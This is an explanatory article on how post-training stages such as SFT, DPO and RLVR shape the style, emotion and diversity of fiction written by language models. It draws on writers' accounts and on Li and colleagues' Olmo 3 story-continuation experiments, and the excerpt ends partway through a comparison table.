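# How alignment training affects the literary quality of AI-written fiction

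## What is post-training, and how could it change a story?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a "token"). Companies build chat assistants from such programs in two steps. They first train a model on an enormous body of varied text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. They then train the base model further to act as an assistant and answer requests. This second step is called post-training, and it produces a chat model. Researchers also call it "alignment", because the goal is to bring the model's behaviour into line with what people want.

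Chat models now write a lot of fiction, and many writers and researchers find it bland, sentimental, repetitive and short on darkness. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists cliché, formulaic structure and sameness from story to story among the usual complaints. Post-training is the natural suspect because it turns the model that learned from human writing into the one people use. Whether it is the cause depends on what it rewards, which differs from stage to stage.

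### Continuing a story and answering a request for one

A base model given the first half of a short story will write a second half, because that is what usually comes next in its training text. Its response to a request is less predictable. According to Fortune (2022), GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, might respond to a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old by writing more phrases like it. By the same logic, a base model told to "write a story about a divorce" can produce a list of other story ideas. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's behavior to its training goal, which was to predict the next word of internet text rather than to do what a user asks.

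A chat model receives the user's words inside a template that marks them as a request, and it replies with a story. Researchers who compare chat models with base models therefore have to prompt them differently. Li and colleagues gave a base model only the opening of a human-written story. They gave the chat models the same opening and an instruction to act as a fiction writer and continue the story to its conclusion, in the same voice and at about a set length. They acknowledge that some of the difference between the outputs may come from the instruction.

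In one of the researchers' examples, a room in a picture has seemed to spill over into the real world, and the painter is now waking up. The base model continued, "Something was terribly wrong. Paul. The painting." The chat model continued, "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed." The human author had the painter smell bacon. The researchers chose the example to illustrate their statistics, so it doesn't show how often the models differ in this way.

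### What each stage rewards

The standard recipe goes back to InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Fiction was part of the recipe from the start, and one of the paper's illustrative prompts is for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. The best public record of a current version is *Olmo 3* by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), who released the data and intermediate versions of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Li and colleagues ran their story experiment on that family.

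**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** comes first. The developers collect requests with example responses and train the model to make each word of the example more probable. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts, with demonstrations by the contractors, and Olmo 3's chat version used 2.15 million. SFT only trains the model to resemble the examples, so the model learns as effectively from a dull story as from a good one. Many examples no longer come from people. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues replaced responses by older OpenAI models with responses by the newer GPT-4.1, so Olmo 3 partly learned to imitate another company's chat model, whose house style could easily carry over.

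**Preference training** comes second and rewards the kind of response a judge picks from a pair. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank several responses to the same prompt, then trained a reward model to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring responses more likely. Olmo 3's preference pairs came from other AI models. For many pairs, the developers simply took the preferred response from a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion. For others, a GPT model acted as judge. Both methods favoured long responses, so the team capped the difference in length between the two responses in a pair at 100 tokens in its chat data.

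**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** is the last training stage in Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as reinforcement learning in which a fixed, rule-based checker replaces the learned reward model. The checker might compare a mathematical answer with a reference or run a program against tests, but no such checker exists for a story. RLVR can still affect fiction through requirements that a program can check, such as a required word or a number of paragraphs, and through habits that carry over from other tasks. There is some evidence of such side effects. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on instructions that a program could check, higher scores on those instructions came with lower scores for general chat. Their final mix kept both scores high by adding ordinary chat requests and having an AI judge score the responses from 0 to 1. Those requests included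 so much role-play that the team limited each named character to ten prompts, after one character, Natsuki, had appeared 1,284 times.

The distinction between base and chat models has also become less clear. Olmo 3's base model was trained on instructions and worked reasoning late in its pretraining. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the chat version then went through SFT on reasoning before its chat SFT. Comparing the two models therefore probably understates the effect of assistant-style data on a model that hasn't been trained on any.

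### Helpfulness and harm

Most post-training has a purpose other than the "safety" that critics often blame for bland AI fiction. Training for helpfulness teaches a model to do what the user asked, in a form that judges like. Training against harmful content teaches it to refuse certain requests or handle them carefully. Ouyang and colleagues named both among their goals, but their method did much more for the first. InstructGPT rarely produced sexual and violent content, but its rate was not significantly lower than GPT-3's, and OpenAI described reliable refusal as an open research problem.

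Developers have since added data for that purpose, though it remains a small part of the one recipe open to inspection. In Olmo 3's chat version, safety prompts make up about 5% of the SFT data and 10% of the preference data, and the list of reinforcement-learning data has no safety category. A category's share of the data is a poor measure of its influence, since a few thousand refusals may be enough to change how a model handles anything that looks like a murder. But refusals are a less likely explanation for a flat story about two sisters dividing their mother's furniture.

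Training for helpfulness could also soften dark stories without any rule against darkness. If judges tend to choose the warmer of two endings, the model learns to write warmer ones. To separate this effect from that of safety training, researchers would need a model with the helpfulness training and none of the safety data, or the reverse.

### The mathematics of preference

Preference training needs a way to turn choices into numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives every text *y* a hidden reward *r(y)* and makes the chance that a judge prefers A to B depend on the difference:

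P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means finding the rewards that best fit the recorded choices.

For fiction, the important assumption is that a single number can capture a story's plot, sentences, mood and length. Suppose two thirds of readers prefer a hopeful ending and one third prefer a bleak one. The formula can't represent two groups with different tastes, so it scores the hopeful ending about 0.7 higher.

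The next step is to train the language model towards high reward without letting it drift too far from where it started. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which for a single prompt is:

maximise: average of r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over texts that π writes, of the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y). It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of drifting. This problem has an exact solution:

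π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The formula multiplies the probability that the reference model gave each text by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Because of the rescaling, a text gains probability only if its factor is above the average factor. The exponential gives the highest-scoring texts so much weight in that average that even a story with exactly the average reward becomes rarer. A strange story can disappear from view because judges like other stories slightly more, even if nobody dislikes it. The smaller β is, the more a slight preference counts.

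The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so any text with zero probability stays at zero. It can only redistribute probability among stories that the model could already write. OpenAI similarly described InstructGPT's post-training, which used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining, as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that is right, the model can still write most of the stranger stories, but they have become improbable.

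Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the same solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Rearranged, it expresses the reward of a text through the two models' probabilities:

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. The formula for the judge's choice then contains only the language model and its reference, so developers can train the model directly on the recorded pairs. This method is called direct preference optimization (DPO). Each update makes the chosen text more probable and the rejected text less probable, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly. In theory, DPO aims for the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a reward model, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that this equivalence depends on an implicit assumption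 and that failures occur where it doesn't hold.

DPO trains a model on the contrast between preferred responses and worse ones. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first used a set of preferred responses for more SFT, and the model's average score on a set of benchmarks, mostly mathematics, code and reasoning, fell from 70.3 to 64.5. When they paired the same responses with much worse ones and applied DPO, the score rose to 72.9. The model learns from whatever differs between the two responses in a pair, whether or not anyone intended it. If preferred stories happen to be tidier, or to end in reconciliation, the model will learn those traits along with any real craft.

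### Mode collapse and temperature

Mode collapse happens when a model keeps producing a few typical outputs even though many good ones are possible. Asked for a hundred stories, it writes roughly the same story each time. Without the KL term in the objective above, the best strategy is to write the highest-scoring text every time, so Rafailov and colleagues credit that term with preserving diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), however, argues that the goal of maximising average reward itself pulls the model towards a single answer. The KL term only counteracts that pull, so preserving diversity depends on careful tuning. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a small β favours collapse when the model cannot represent the ideal spread of answers exactly, which is the normal case.

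*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that, on planning tasks, diversity kept falling throughout training without a KL term. With the term, the model kept some of the base model's diversity but had lower training accuracy. Olmo 3's developers, like many teams now, left the term out of their reinforcement learning because removing it allows larger changes to the model and had not made training unstable. None of this work measured stories, but it gives good reason to expect them to become less varied.

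The obvious remedy is to make the model's choices more random by raising its temperature. At each step a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the program draws one. (It raises each to the power 1/T and rescales.) A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, lower settings favour the likeliest words, and higher settings give unlikely words more of a chance. But temperature works on one token at a time, so raising it can produce surprising spellings as well as surprising plots. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, tested different temperatures on computer programs, which are easy to check. Both very low and very high temperatures reduced the number of different working programs. For their story experiment, Li and colleagues used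 a fairly high temperature of 1.2 and excluded the least likely words.

### Three meanings of "literary quality"

People who argue about post-training and fiction often mean different things by quality. One meaning is how good a single story is. Another is diversity, or how much a model's stories differ from one another, which a reader can't judge from just one story. The third is what the stories depict, such as whether a villain is allowed to be cruel or an ending unhappy when the story calls for it.

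A training method can improve one of these and damage another. Shypula and colleagues had an AI judge rate the quality and similarity of stories written from 100 creative-writing prompts. Stories from models with preference training were 4.6 standard deviations more alike than those from base models, but also 2.2 standard deviations better. On a combined measure, which multiplies the quality of two stories by their difference, the preference-trained models scored 1.5 standard deviations higher. Whether these models are more or less diverse than base models therefore depends on whether incoherent stories count. The combined measure can also hide a loss of diversity, since a large enough gain in quality will outweigh it. For programs, Shypula and colleagues could compare valid outputs alone, and among these the preference-trained models repeated themselves more than models with only SFT.

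Li and colleagues found that post-training narrowed the themes, emotions and style of stories, but they make no claim about whether the stories got worse. Quality can also change without much change in what a model depicts. Ouyang and colleagues report that contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's 85% of the time, while the rate of sexual and violent content hardly changed.

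## What do writers report when they compare base models with chat models?

Some of the strongest claims about post-training and fiction come from people who wrote with GPT-3 or a closely related model before ChatGPT existed, and then tried ChatGPT. They were trying to write an essay or a joke, not running experiments, and they found ChatGPT duller to work with.

### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara published "Ghosts", an essay about her sister's death, in The Believer in August 2021. She wrote it in OpenAI's Playground. She explained on Literary Hub's *Chatbot vs Writer* that a user typed some text there and GPT-3 continued it in a similar style. Vara began with a line about her sister's cancer diagnosis. GPT-3 continued with a story in which the sister recovers and everyone is happy. Vara found this hard to read, so she added more of what had really happened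 and tried again. The finished essay contains nine such stories, each with more of her writing and less of the model's.

In one passage that a model wrote about Vara and her sister, they are waiting at a stoplight when one takes the other's hand, "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with". Vara told Counter Craft's *Processing* in a 2025 interview that she found passages like this beautifully written. But her sister never did such a thing, and correcting the model's inventions pushed her towards a truer account. In an aside, she said that GPT-3 tended to write more "creative" and "original" prose than ChatGPT, which made her fairly confident that someone could build a more interesting model. She also described how her father, who is Indian, asked ChatGPT to edit an email, and it changed "then only", which is correct in Indian English, to "only then". In fiction, the same correction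 to a page of dialogue would erase a character's voice.

GPT-3 had no post-training, yet it gave Vara's first attempt a happy ending, which complicates the case against post-training. Given one line, the model wrote a commonplace story. It came closer to her voice and feelings as she gave it more of her own prose to continue. ChatGPT was not tested this way. Vara said that its extra training in conversation made it less effective at continuing text. The novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan, who co-hosted the podcast, found this when she tried to get ChatGPT to complete some text. She then asked it for banter for the show, and it made her and her co-host sound like "congenial robots".

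Simon Rich, a humorist and former *Saturday Night Live* writer, had a similar experience with jokes and poems. In 2022 a friend at OpenAI showed him code-davinci-002, a relative of GPT-3 built to write computer code, which had not gone through ChatGPT's assistant training. On the radio programme This American Life, Rich read some of its headlines in the style of the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, including "Experts warn that war in Ukraine could become even more boring". The reporter, David Kestenbaum, had asked ChatGPT for the same kind of headline and got "Area Cat Declares Martial Law on Living Room, Enforces Strict 8:00 PM Curfew". Rich rated code-davinci-002's jokes below professional standard but better than most people could write. He thought some by a newer, unreleased model were good enough for *The Onion*, including "Girlfriend loves you for who you pretended to be".

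Rich edited *I Am Code* (2023), a book of code-davinci-002's poems, with Brent Katz and Josh Morgenthau. An extract in Daily Maverick, *The tortured ‘I’ in AI*, compares the model with ChatGPT. Asked for an original poem about humans, ChatGPT wrote rhyming lines such as "My purpose is to serve, to learn, to evolve". When the editors asked code-davinci-002 how it felt about humans, it wrote "my creator is dead" nine times and then "HELP ME" eight times.

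When the editors asked code-davinci-002 for a cheerful, upbeat poem about humans, it wrote that it was a god with the power to end the world, then repeated "I am the god" indefinitely. The poem isn't bland, but that may be due as much to a technical fault as to a lack of politeness training, because base models easily get stuck repeating a phrase. A reader may enjoy it more than ChatGPT's couplets, but the model failed to write a cheerful poem.

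The editors also steered the model towards gloomy poems. They didn't alter what it wrote, but they prompted it with its own imitations of poets they admired and asked it to write about its hardships, its joys and its ambivalence about the human world. Later they just told it which poems they liked best and asked for more. They admit that the book might have been different if they had picked the most cheerful poems. *I Am Code* is therefore good evidence that the model could write dark, odd verse, but not that it usually did. The poet Sharon Olds, a Pulitzer Prize winner, thought the poems good enough to put their author on the waiting list for a graduate writing programme. Most of the poets the editors approached apparently had no interest in reading them.

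### Gwern's lower bound

The essayist Gwern Branwen has made the most general argument from experiences like these. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern agrees that chat models write badly, and complains of a "chipper clever tone" and relentless contrasts that exhaust the reader. But Gwern argues that a bad story sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because the prompt may have been wrong or training may have made good writing rare. One good sample is enough to prove that the model can write well.

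Gwern's claim that a chat model's fiction sets a lower bound on the underlying model's ability is hard to dispute, and it fits the mathematics of preference training, which can make a story very improbable without making it impossible. Gwern also argues that if a model can still produce "boring and hacky" work after extensive training to be boring, the underlying model must be much better. That doesn't follow from the lower bound, since the true ability could be only slightly higher. Gwern therefore needs separate evidence that base models write well, and says that GPT-4's base version writes very differently from the chat version and that GPT-3 samples from June 2020 still read well.

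The second is more interesting because Gwern contrasts it with progress in programming, where GPT-4 was far ahead of the GPT-3 of 2020. If general ability rose that much and fiction hardly improved, something must have held fiction back, and post-training is an obvious candidate. But the samples may also make GPT-3's fiction look better than it was. Gwern chose them, and a short passage can be striking even if the model would have lost track of the story two pages later. A program has to work from beginning to end, so GPT-3's worst weakness may matter less in the fiction samples people like to share than it does in code.

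Gwern's best example is poetry. Early ChatGPT kept writing rhyming verse even when users asked for unrhymed poems, and some researchers concluded that language models were inherently incapable of poetry. That conclusion was wrong, since several poems by the base model code-davinci-002 don't rhyme. Gwern tentatively attributes ChatGPT's rhyming either to an interaction between post-training and the way models divide text into tokens, which hides spelling and sound, or to the tastes of the people who rated the poems.

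Gwern also wondered whether a new open base model, perhaps with a better method of drawing text from it, would suddenly transform high-end writing as the image generator Stable Diffusion had transformed illustration. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), Gwern reported more gradual progress. Writers could now "curate good stuff" out of current models by having them generate many ideas, rank them and develop the best. Gwern also asks a model for edits, which tend to push the text towards ChatGPT's style, and then reverses them to show the model what to avoid. These results support the lower-bound principle, since better prompting produced better writing. They also suggest that a writer can recover some of what post-training hides without going back to a base model.

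### Lambert's explanation from inside the training process

Nathan Lambert works on post-training for the Olmo models and wrote a book on RLHF. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, he reports that the chatty style of today's assistants comes almost entirely from post-training. He adds that many of his colleagues prefer models that score lower on popular chat leaderboards. These are an insider's observations, but his explanation of why the style is so dull combines knowledge of how companies train models with conjecture about how that training affects their prose.

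| Cause | What Lambert reports about practice | What he conjectures about writing |
|---|---|---|
| Competing goals | Preference training balances helpfulness, clarity, honesty and other aims. Style is harder to measure. | Training does little to improve style. |
| Averaged preferences | Companies design a few predictable personalities for "the average user". | Quirks disappear, because users disagree about what good writing is. |
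| Easy reading | Companies often pay the people who create training data per item. | Those people have a reason to move on from complex, rich answers. |
| Easier signals | Training picks up biases towards flattery and length. | The fainter signal of good writing gets lost. |
| Neutrality | Developers train models not to express strong opinions. | Prose loses the conviction of the best writing. |
| Money | GPT-4.5 wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI soon withdrew it as too slow and uneconomic. | No company is ready to give up skill in mathematics or coding for better writing. |

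Lambert gives no measurements for the conjectures, and they aren't equally strong. The conjecture about averaged preferences has the most support, because a single reward score can't represent divided tastes. The effect of payment per item is more speculative, and testing it would require comparing people paid by the item with people paid by the hour. It also applies less directly to a recipe like Olmo 3's, where AI models supplied the preference pairs.

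Lambert is writing about prose in general, and neutrality seems to explain dull essays better than dull stories, since a short story can be superb without expressing an opinion. His idea does lead him to expect "wackier" models such as xAI's Grok to write better, which researchers could check. He also names an exception to his point about money, the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose developers he believes took care over creative writing.

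Lambert thinks base models show that great writing is possible, but he calls them "far from reliable" and says they handle variations in users' requests poorly. He therefore doesn't think the remedy is simply to use a base model.

### Selection, prompts and dates

All these writers chose which samples to show. One editor of *I Am Code* was reading hundreds of code-davinci-002's poems every day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one poem in a hundred is good and that each poem is independent of the others. The chance of finding at least one good poem among *N* is

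1 − (1 − 0.01)^N

If each poem has a 1% chance of being good, the chance of getting at least one good poem from 200 is about 87%. A patient editor can therefore assemble a good book from a model whose typical poem is poor. The comparison of headlines on This American Life was also uneven, because Rich brought favourites from a long period of playing with the base model, while Kestenbaum had asked ChatGPT for headlines during their conversation.

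Selection also favours variety, because an erratic model can produce a better best poem than a steady one even if its average is lower. So writers who admire the finest passages from base models don't necessarily contradict Shypula and colleagues, whose AI judge scored stories from preference-trained models higher on average. If a chat model's 200 poems are nearly identical, an editor gains very little by reading them all, so the loss of diversity lowers the quality of what someone willing to search can find.

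Some of the credit for a good sample belongs to whoever wrote the prompt. Sean Goedecke makes this point about a celebrated GPT-3 joke in which the narrator starts a new job supervising a bottomless pit. The human prompt supplied the premise and much of the wording, with blanks for the model to fill, so Goedecke calls it a human joke that the model fleshed out in the most straightforward way. The same problem is more serious in Vara's essay, because by the later stories GPT-3 was continuing long stretches of prose by an accomplished writer. Most people give ChatGPT far less help than that.

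The models also differ in more than their post-training. GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from different years and had different pretraining. Code-davinci-002 and the first ChatGPT are a closer match, since *I Am Code* says both derive from the same GPT-3 model, but code-davinci-002 was designed for code. Familiarity may also affect writers' judgments. Rich remembers screaming with shock when he first saw a machine write a poem, in 2022. Anyone who reads ChatGPT's prose every day has had time to get sick of its habits, while few people have read enough base-model writing for that to happen.

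In 2025, a recreational novelist who had once run a flash-fiction review argued on an internet forum that AI couldn't yet write good fiction. The novelist cited stories by DeepSeek's model and an experimental OpenAI model, which seemed to take the most obvious option at every level, from the theme (grief) down to the metaphor. Three months later, the novelist withdrew the verdict after reading stories by Claude Opus 4, which is a chat model from Anthropic rather than a base model. One was about a woman who oversleeps, calls in sick and goes to a farmers' market with her partner. The novelist found faults in it but thought a decent literary review might plausibly take it.

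The prompts had changed along with the model. The author had asked DeepSeek for a story worthy of a particular magazine, but told Claude to be subtle, avoid clichés and trust the reader, and then asked for something sparer still. Readers disagreed about the result, and one called it the usual slop. The author also expected to get bored after fifty such stories, and suspected that a base model would do even better, but did not test this. Still, whatever made the earlier stories so obvious, a newer chat model and a better prompt were enough to change one sceptical editor's mind. That counts against any claim that a post-trained model is bound to write badly.

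A fair comparison would use versions of a single pretrained model that differ only in post-training. Each version would continue the same opening pages by a human writer, and the chat version would do so both with and without an instruction, to separate the effect of the instruction from that of the training. Researchers would choose the best temperature for each version, since a setting that works well for one may work badly for another, and would keep the length and number of drafts the same. Readers who didn't know which model wrote each draft would judge a random one, since most users see only one, and the best of perhaps fifty, to test what a patient writer could get. Li and colleagues' experiment with Olmo 3 does compare versions that differ only in post-training, but it doesn't show which stories readers would rather finish.

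## What does each stage of post-training do to a story?

Li and colleagues had four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model finish stories that people had written. The versions were the base model and the model after each stage of its post-training: SFT, DPO (the preference training) and RLVR. The researchers compared every continuation with the ending the story's human author wrote.

*The New Yorker* published 3,023 of the stories, all under 5,000 words, between 1945 and 2019. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection that 28 recruited writers wrote from prompts in workshops. The last 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish without an editor's approval. The researchers cut each story at 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its length and had each model version write five continuations from each cut.

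### Topic, emotion and style

The first measure is the unevenness of topic jumps. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the lists for two neighbouring sentences is the size of the jump between them, and

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps ÷ average jump

A story gets a high score if it stays in one kitchen for a page and then skips ten years, and a low score if every sentence moves it forward by the same amount, however far it travels in total.

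To measure emotion, Li and colleagues used a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) to give each sentence one of 28 labels. They counted anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and grouped surprise with curiosity, confusion and realization. The labels describe the feeling a sentence expresses, so a murder reported in a factual sentence could count as neutral. A fall in conflict is therefore only weak evidence that the plots have become gentler.

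For style, a second embedding model represented how each sentence was written rather than what it was about. Style distance compares the model's sentences with the human ones and is about zero when the two sets have the same mix of styles. Style spread is how much the stories differ from one another, with the human stories set at 1. The averages for *The New Yorker* were:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
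|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Conflict (% of sentences) | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity (%) | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Neutral (%) | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Style distance from human | – | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Style spread | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The final model's topic jumps were 22% less uneven than the human authors'. It alternated less between staying on a topic and jumping away from it. It didn't stick more closely to its subject overall, since its average jump was slightly larger than theirs. When the researchers shuffled the sentences within each ending, unevenness fell by 0.023 in the human endings but by only 0.005 in the final model's. Most of the difference between them therefore came from the order of the sentences.

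In one example from Li and colleagues, friends are drinking in a pub. The human author has them sing, mentions that they're all taking cabs home, and goes straight to "Election day is finally here, my friends." The final model's version stays in the pub while the friends plan a street dance. Li and colleagues call the human author's technique a splice and the model's a bridge. They looked for examples among pairs with large differences in unevenness, so most pairs will differ less than this.

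The loss of unevenness is clearest where the model has the most story left to write. At the 40% cut, the base model (0.106) almost matched the human authors (0.107), while the final model scored 0.083. At the 90% cut, the base model was slightly more even than the post-trained versions, but continuations from that point are only a few sentences long, so the measure is less reliable there.

The emotional change was selective. Fear and nervousness made up 8% of human sentences and 10% of the final model's, and sadness and loss rose from 9% to 11%. The main losses were friction between characters and the sense of finding something out. The classifier is crude and matched GPT-5.5's labels on only 66% of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that its mistakes shrink real differences rather than create false ones, and in their simulation a true gap of 20 percentage points appeared as about 10.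 Their argument depends on the classifier making the same mistakes on human and machine text.

Stories from a single model might vary less than stories by hundreds of *New Yorker* authors simply because they share one source, so Li and colleagues also compared the five continuations that each version of the model wrote from the same opening. The variation in style among them was 83% of the base model's level after SFT, 37% after DPO and 43% after RLVR. A user who asks the final model for five ways to end a story will get a narrower choice than the base model would give.

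### Problems with the base model's scores

The base model's scores are the least trustworthy in the table. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 16 for the human authors and 15 for the final model. The researchers' software started a new sentence only after a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so many of the long "sentences" may be run-on or broken text. The high temperature setting would make such text more likely.

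Li and colleagues suggest that the base model was too emotional because emotional genres are over-represented on the web. That could explain the surplus of surprise, which appeared in all three collections. But the surplus of conflict appeared only with *The New Yorker*. For Tell Me A Story, 12% of the base model's sentences expressed conflict, compared with 11% of the human ones, and for StoryStar both figures were about 10%. The surplus of conflict therefore seems more likely to come from something about how this model handled *New Yorker* openings, perhaps including broken text, than from a general tendency to write conflict.

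The base model also lacked the instruction that the other versions received. When the researchers gave it that instruction as plain text, its style spread on a matched set of *New Yorker* stories fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 without any training. The SFT version scored 0.52 on the same set, so nearly all of the fall in style spread between the base model and SFT came from the prompt. DPO then reduced the spread to 0.34, which the prompt can't explain because the SFT and DPO versions received the same one.

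The instruction had much less effect on emotion. Conflict and surprise together fell from 79% of the base model's sentences to 69%, still far above the SFT version's 37%. The unevenness of topic jumps rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost exactly the human level of 0.101 for those stories. This strengthens the finding about topics, because the base model with the same instruction moved between topics about as unevenly as the human authors did, and the final model didn't.

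### Checks on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with the base and chat versions of three other models: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-3-12B. Topic jumps became more even for every model and every collection of stories, though with *New Yorker* openings Gemma's score only fell from 0.096 to 0.095. The combined share of conflict and surprise also dropped in all nine cases. With *New Yorker* openings, it fell from 68% to 39% for Qwen, from 68% to 35% for Llama and from 55% to 33% for Gemma.

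The effect on style was less consistent across models. On *The New Yorker*, Gemma's spread fell from 0.47 to 0.09 and Qwen's from 0.41 to 0.30, but Llama's rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.41. All three base models varied less than half as much as the human authors, while Olmo's had six times the human spread. Olmo's result therefore reflects its own base model in this set-up more than base models in general.

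### Flattening or good editing?

Li and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the objection that post-training may simply be good editing. An editor also cuts melodrama, smooths erratic prose and makes the style consistent, and these changes would improve the base model's stories if it writes too many angry sentences in too many styles.

Their first reason is that post-training overshoots. They write that on each emotional measure, the final model ends up on the opposite side of the human level from the base model, and farther from it. Their figures contradict this for two of the three measures. For conflict, the base model was 26.7 percentage points above the human level and the final model was 12.3 below it, so the gap more than halved. For surprise and curiosity, the gap shrank from 11.5 points to 8.0. The gap grew only for neutral sentences, and only slightly, from 15.5 points to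 16.4. Overall, post-training brought the emotional mix of these stories closer to the human one.

The figures support a narrower version of the argument. SFT came closest to the human level on all three measures. After SFT, the combined share of conflict and surprise was 4.4 points below the human share. DPO then reduced it further, widening the gap to 19 points.

But this second step isn't a general rule. On *The New Yorker*, the chat versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma finished within about two points of the human share of conflict and surprise. On the other two collections they finished above it, and Llama's share was more than twice the human one. Of the four families, only Olmo's chat version became much less emotional than the human authors. These results offer little support for the idea that post-training always removes emotion from stories, though a model can match the human average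 and still put the emotion in the wrong places.

The second reason, which concerns style, is stronger. *The New Yorker* publishes professionally edited prose, and post-training moved Olmo's style away from it, increasing the distance from 0.25 to 0.52. The distance also grew for Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The base model's styles were so scattered that they overlapped with almost everything, including the magazine's, so its small distance doesn't mean that any one of its passages read like a *New Yorker* story.

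Olmo's distance from the other two collections shrank, from 0.088 to 0.018 for Tell Me A Story and from 0.024 to 0.018 for StoryStar. The model therefore moved towards the human writing found in workshops and on free websites, which could still be called editing for a different kind of publication.

The final model wrote in much the same way whatever it was continuing, which is hard to explain as editing. The largest style distance between any two of the human collections was 0.61, and between the final model's versions of them it was 0.01. The share of conflict and surprise varied by 17.8 points across the human collections and by 3.3 across the model's. The prompt included an instruction to keep the story's tone, style and voice. A good editor following that instruction would leave a *New Yorker* story and a StoryStar story sounding different, and wouldn't make five alternative endings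 more alike.

"Flattening" therefore accurately describes the loss of variety and of responsiveness to the original, but not the change in emotion, much of which was a correction. Li and colleagues asked no readers, so we don't know whether readers would notice either change, and some might well prefer a smooth ending to a scattered one. The measures also exclude plot and character, so they would not detect that a model gave every story the same names and settings.

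### Which stage narrows stories most?

The cleanest comparison in Li and colleagues' experiment is between SFT and DPO, because both versions had the same prompt and wrote continuations of similar length. DPO moved every measure in the *New Yorker* table further from the human level. RLVR then changed very little.

The effect of SFT is harder to isolate because the chat format alone can make stories more alike. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five chat models the same tasks with and without the usual chat template. With the template, the average difference in meaning between ten responses to the same prompt was 15% to 27% smaller for stories from Reddit writing prompts and 29% to 55% smaller for short everyday stories. They suspect that models learn to associate the template with a narrow way of responding. If so, post-training still causes the narrowing, but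 a writer could avoid part of it by leaving out the template.

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, separated the effect of training from the effect of the chat format. They took 53 writing prompts from Reddit and added the first 20 tokens of a human story to each, which gave base models enough guidance to write a story in the same plain format as chat models. The chat models' stories were still more alike, so training reduces diversity even when the format stays the same. Using the chat template made their stories even more alike.

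Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested each stage of two earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo models. SFT and DPO both reduced diversity, DPO more sharply, and RLVR, which only the newer model had, made little difference. The clearest sign was a fall in recall, which is roughly the proportion of human stories from Reddit that have something similar among the model's stories. Precision, the proportion of the model's stories that resemble the human ones, rose across the chat models even as their recall fell.

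Two other teams found the largest loss of diversity at SFT. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, used a separate language model to measure how predictable the last of ten responses to a prompt was from the other nine, treating more predictable sets as less diverse. They tested Olmo 2 on general requests and on prompts designed to invite varied answers, but limited responses to 100 tokens, so few could be proper stories. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much responses differed in meaning on 15 tasks, one of which was story writing. They followed both the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and a version that reasons at length before answering.

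The table gives the percentage of the base model's diversity remaining after each stage. The measures differ, so the timing of the losses is more informative than their exact size.

| Experiment | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: style of five endings to one story, Olmo 3 (32B) | 83 | 37 | 43 |
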